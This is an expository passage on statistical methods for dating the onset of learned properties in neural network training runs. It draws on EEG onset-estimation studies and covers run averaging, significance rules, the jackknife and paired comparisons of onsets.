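Researchers often plot the average of several runs, which hides sudden changes if they happen at different steps in different runs. Suppose one run jumps from 0.5 to 0.95 at step 4,000 and another makes the same jump at step 7,000. Their average is 0.5 until step 4,000, 0.725 until step 7,000 and 0.95 afterwards. The estimated onset from this average is step 4,000 with a threshold of 0.7, but step 7,000 with a threshold of 0.8.

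When many runs are averaged, their jumps merge into a smooth slope. The example curve could be such an average, just as it could be the average of 1,000 properties that each jump at their own step. If it is an average of runs, 44% of them have jumped when it crosses 0.7 at step 3,578, and 89% have when it crosses 0.9 at step 11,314. Every network is then at either 0.5 or 0.95, so the threshold only selects a percentile of the onset dates and doesn't measure how well any network represents the property.

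Psychologists met this problem long before neural networks. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a study of how people learn to sort objects by a rule, points out that people may discover the rule suddenly but at different times, so the group average mixes those who have found it with those who have not. It cites William Estes's early warning that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same average. *Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists, traces the concern back to the 1930s and argues that averaging over animals made learning look slow and gradual when many of them went from novice to expert quickly.

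Individual learning curves do not always rise suddenly, however. The psychologist Harris followed a suggestion by Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) and fitted a separate curve to each rat in a conditioning experiment. The rats' responses often began after a delay, but then increased relatively gradually. A second model fitted the data just as well as the original curve. In this model, the strength of learning grows smoothly from the start, but the rat responds only once that strength passes a threshold. A delay followed by a rise is therefore compatible with learning that began on the first trial.

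For neural networks, the remedy is to date each run separately and plot the individual curves behind the average. Some researchers might instead align the runs at their own onsets before averaging, which can reveal a shared jump but can also create one. By definition, the score at a first crossing is at or above the threshold and every earlier score is below it, so even pure noise aligned this way would rise suddenly at the onset. The jump therefore needs to be larger than the one the same procedure produces on simulated curves that have no jump.

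### Onsets in brain recordings

Researchers can't check an estimated onset in a trained network against a known answer. Neuroscientists have the same problem, so they have simulated recordings in which the true onset is known.

Much of their debate concerns cluster-based permutation tests. These tests compare two conditions at every moment, group neighboring moments with large differences into clusters, and add up the differences in each cluster. They then compare these totals with totals from data with shuffled condition labels. Each cluster gets a single p-value, so a significant result doesn't show that the effect is present at the cluster's first moment. The documentation of FieldTrip, a software toolbox for brain recordings, therefore advises against reporting a significant cluster as lying between two particular times.

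Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) measured how inaccurate the start of a cluster is as an estimate of the onset. As Rousselet describes, they added a known signal to noise from one person's EEG and repeated the test 10,000 times. The most common estimate was later than the true onset, but more than 20% of the estimates were too early, and more than 10% were off by 40 milliseconds or more.

It was hard to judge whether these errors were unusually large without other methods for comparison. Rousselet ran a similar simulation with six methods, using 50 trials of noise and 50 trials with a signal that began at 160 milliseconds. On average, all six estimated the onset too late. Cluster tests did fairly well, and a change-point method did better. A popular correction that limits the share of false positives among significant results had the smallest bias but by far the most variable estimates, and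 it put the onset too early in about a third of the simulations.

Nalborczyk and Bürkner used nearly the same signal to test a Bayesian alternative. Their model fits a smooth curve to everyone's data together and allows for differences between participants. At each moment, it gives the odds that the two conditions differ in the expected direction. The onset is the first moment when those odds exceed a chosen threshold, such as 10 to 1.

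| Method | Bias, one person (ms) | Average error, one person (ms) | Too early, one person | Average error, group of 20 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change point | 24 | 24.8 | 5.6% | 6.5 |
| Cluster test | 34 | 34.0 | 0.3% | 7.6 |
| False-discovery correction | 22 | 48.6 | 32.3% | 102.5 |
| Bayesian smooth model | not tested | not tested | not tested | 2.8 |

The figures for one person come from Rousselet, and those for groups from Nalborczyk and Bürkner. The average errors don't distinguish early estimates from late ones. The last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because the data from 20 people were pooled before the onset was estimated.

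The Bayesian method had an average bias of only 0.1 milliseconds. The paper's other summary figures call for some caution, because its column for root-mean-square error repeats the size of the bias, and the two can't be equal when the estimates vary. The simulated signal was also smooth, which suits a smooth model, and the method would probably have more trouble dating an abrupt change. The authors note that the results depend on the flexibility of the curve and the chosen odds.

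They also tried the methods on real recordings from 32 people, using a classifier's accuracy at each moment as the score, much like a probe curve. The true onset was unknown, so they compared estimates from different groups of 16 people. For the three methods that had done best in the simulations, the onsets differed by about 1 millisecond when the groups were nearly the same and about 10 milliseconds when they had few people in common. Researchers with enough training runs could check their onset rules the same way.

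Training more networks narrows the interval around an estimated onset date but does not remove the estimate's bias. In Rousselet's simulations, estimating the onset separately for each of 20 people and taking the median reduced the variance of the change-point estimates from 263 to 16 square milliseconds, but the bias stayed at 24 milliseconds. Using the 10th percentile of the individual onsets instead of the median nearly removed the bias. However, he could choose that percentile only because he knew the true onset, and the right choice would differ for other signals.

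The change-point method also had an advantage, because Rousselet set it to find two changes. It would therefore have returned an onset even if the conditions did not differ.

### When more data makes the onset earlier

Several of these methods date an effect to the first moment it is statistically significant. For probes, the equivalent rule is to report the first checkpoint where accuracy is significantly above the baseline. The date then depends on the size of the test set, even though the rule looks less arbitrary than a threshold of 0.7.

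FieldTrip's *How can I determine the onset of an effect?* explains that a weak effect early in the rise can become significant just because there are more trials. A t-score is the average difference between two conditions, divided by its standard deviation and multiplied by the square root of the number of trials. Adding trials increases the t-score without systematically changing the difference or the standard deviation.

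The table gives onset dates for the example curve. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, accuracy has to exceed 0.5 by 1.645 standard errors. Each date is the step at which the true curve reaches that threshold.

| Test items | Accuracy needed | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.582 | 1,892 |
| 400 | 0.541 | 1,269 |
| 1,600 | 0.521 | 875 |
| 10,000 | 0.508 | 546 |

The onset approaches step 0 as the number of items grows, because the example curve starts to rise immediately. A study that tested one property on 100 items and another on 1,600 would date the second more than 1,000 steps earlier, even if the network learned both at the same rate. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because adding items narrows the interval around step 3,578 without moving its center.

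The significance rule is a valid way to find how early a given experiment can detect the effect. To estimate when the effect began, FieldTrip instead recommends fitting a model, such as a straight line through the rising part of the curve, and finding where the line meets zero. On the example curve, the line through the steepest point meets the 0.5 baseline at step 770, regardless of the number of items. But the estimate again depends on the choice of axis, since the corresponding line on a logarithmic axis meets the baseline at step 1,472.

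### Leaving out one run at a time

If each run's curve is very noisy, estimating each run's onset separately may work badly, but the average over runs is much less noisy. Liesefeld (2018), in *Estimating the Timing of Cognitive Operations With MEG/EEG Latency Measures*, describes a compromise for brain recordings called the jackknife. With n participants, researchers compute n averages, each leaving out one participant, and find the onset of each. The variation among these onsets indicates how uncertain the onset of the full average is.

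The leave-one-out averages share almost all their data, so their onsets vary much less than those of individual participants. In the simplest case, where the onset of an average equals the average of the onsets, leaving out one participant moves the result by only 1/(n − 1) of that participant's distance from the mean. This small spread would make the t-value from an ordinary t-test too large, so researchers divide it by n − 1.

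Kiesel, Miller and colleagues, in *Measurement of ERP latency differences*, tested the jackknife by shifting real EEG recordings by a known amount, about 8 milliseconds in one set of simulations, and checking which procedures recovered the shift. Across five kinds of brain response, the jackknife was generally the most accurate and the most likely to detect a real difference, without producing extra false positives. It worked best when they dated a response by when it reached a set fraction of its peak, or by when a set fraction of the area under it had accumulated.

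The jackknife suits training runs whose curves are noisy but rise gradually. It is less reliable when each run jumps at a different training step. The average curve then rises in a few large jumps, and leaving out one run may move the threshold crossing from one jump to the next or not move it at all. The individual curves should show which case applies.

### Comparing two onsets

Most claims about onsets concern a difference, such as whether one property appears before another. Researchers sometimes compute a separate interval for each onset and conclude nothing if the intervals overlap. This can miss a clear difference, because if one property appears later than usual in a run, the other may too.

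Consider five invented runs in which a network learns two properties.

| Run | Onset of property 1 | Onset of property 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 2,900 | 500 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 3,300 | 300 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 4,300 | 700 |
| 4 | 4,200 | 4,600 | 400 |
| 5 | 4,800 | 5,400 | 600 |

The 95% interval for the average onset is about 2,420 to 4,780 steps for property 1 and 2,850 to 5,350 steps for property 2. These intervals mostly overlap, but property 1 came first in every run. The differences within runs have a mean of 500 steps and a standard deviation of 158, which gives a 95% interval of about 300 to 700 steps for the average difference. If the onsets had come from ten unrelated runs, that interval would be about −930 to 1,930 steps, and the order would be uncertain.

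If a slower run delays every onset by the same proportion, ratios are more suitable than differences. Property 2 came about 14% later, with an interval of 8% to 21%, calculated on the logarithms of the ratios and then converted back.

A bootstrap can preserve the pairing at every level. Each repetition draws a set of runs and calculates both onsets from them. If the two properties share test items, as two squares on an Othello board do, it also uses the same draw of games for both. Each repetition gives the difference between the two onsets, and the interval comes from the spread of those differences. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography* similarly used bootstrap tests to obtain intervals for the time between peaks in brain activity. Reblitz-Richardson reports a paired bootstrap interval when comparing the fragility of fine-tuned models,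 and the same approach could also be used for onsets.

Taking the difference between two onset dates can also remove bias. If a method dates both properties 20 steps late, the difference is still correct. Rousselet confirmed this with two simulated groups of 20 people, where the change-point method dated each group late but estimated the difference between them without visible bias. The biases cancel only if they are equal, and they may not be if one curve is steeper, noisier or measured on fewer items than the other. Pairing the runs doesn't correct for that.

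With only one training run, researchers can still pair the test items and calculate an interval for the difference between two onset dates. The interval shows whether the order of the dates would hold with other items or other probe fits on that network. They have to train another network to find out whether the order would hold there too.
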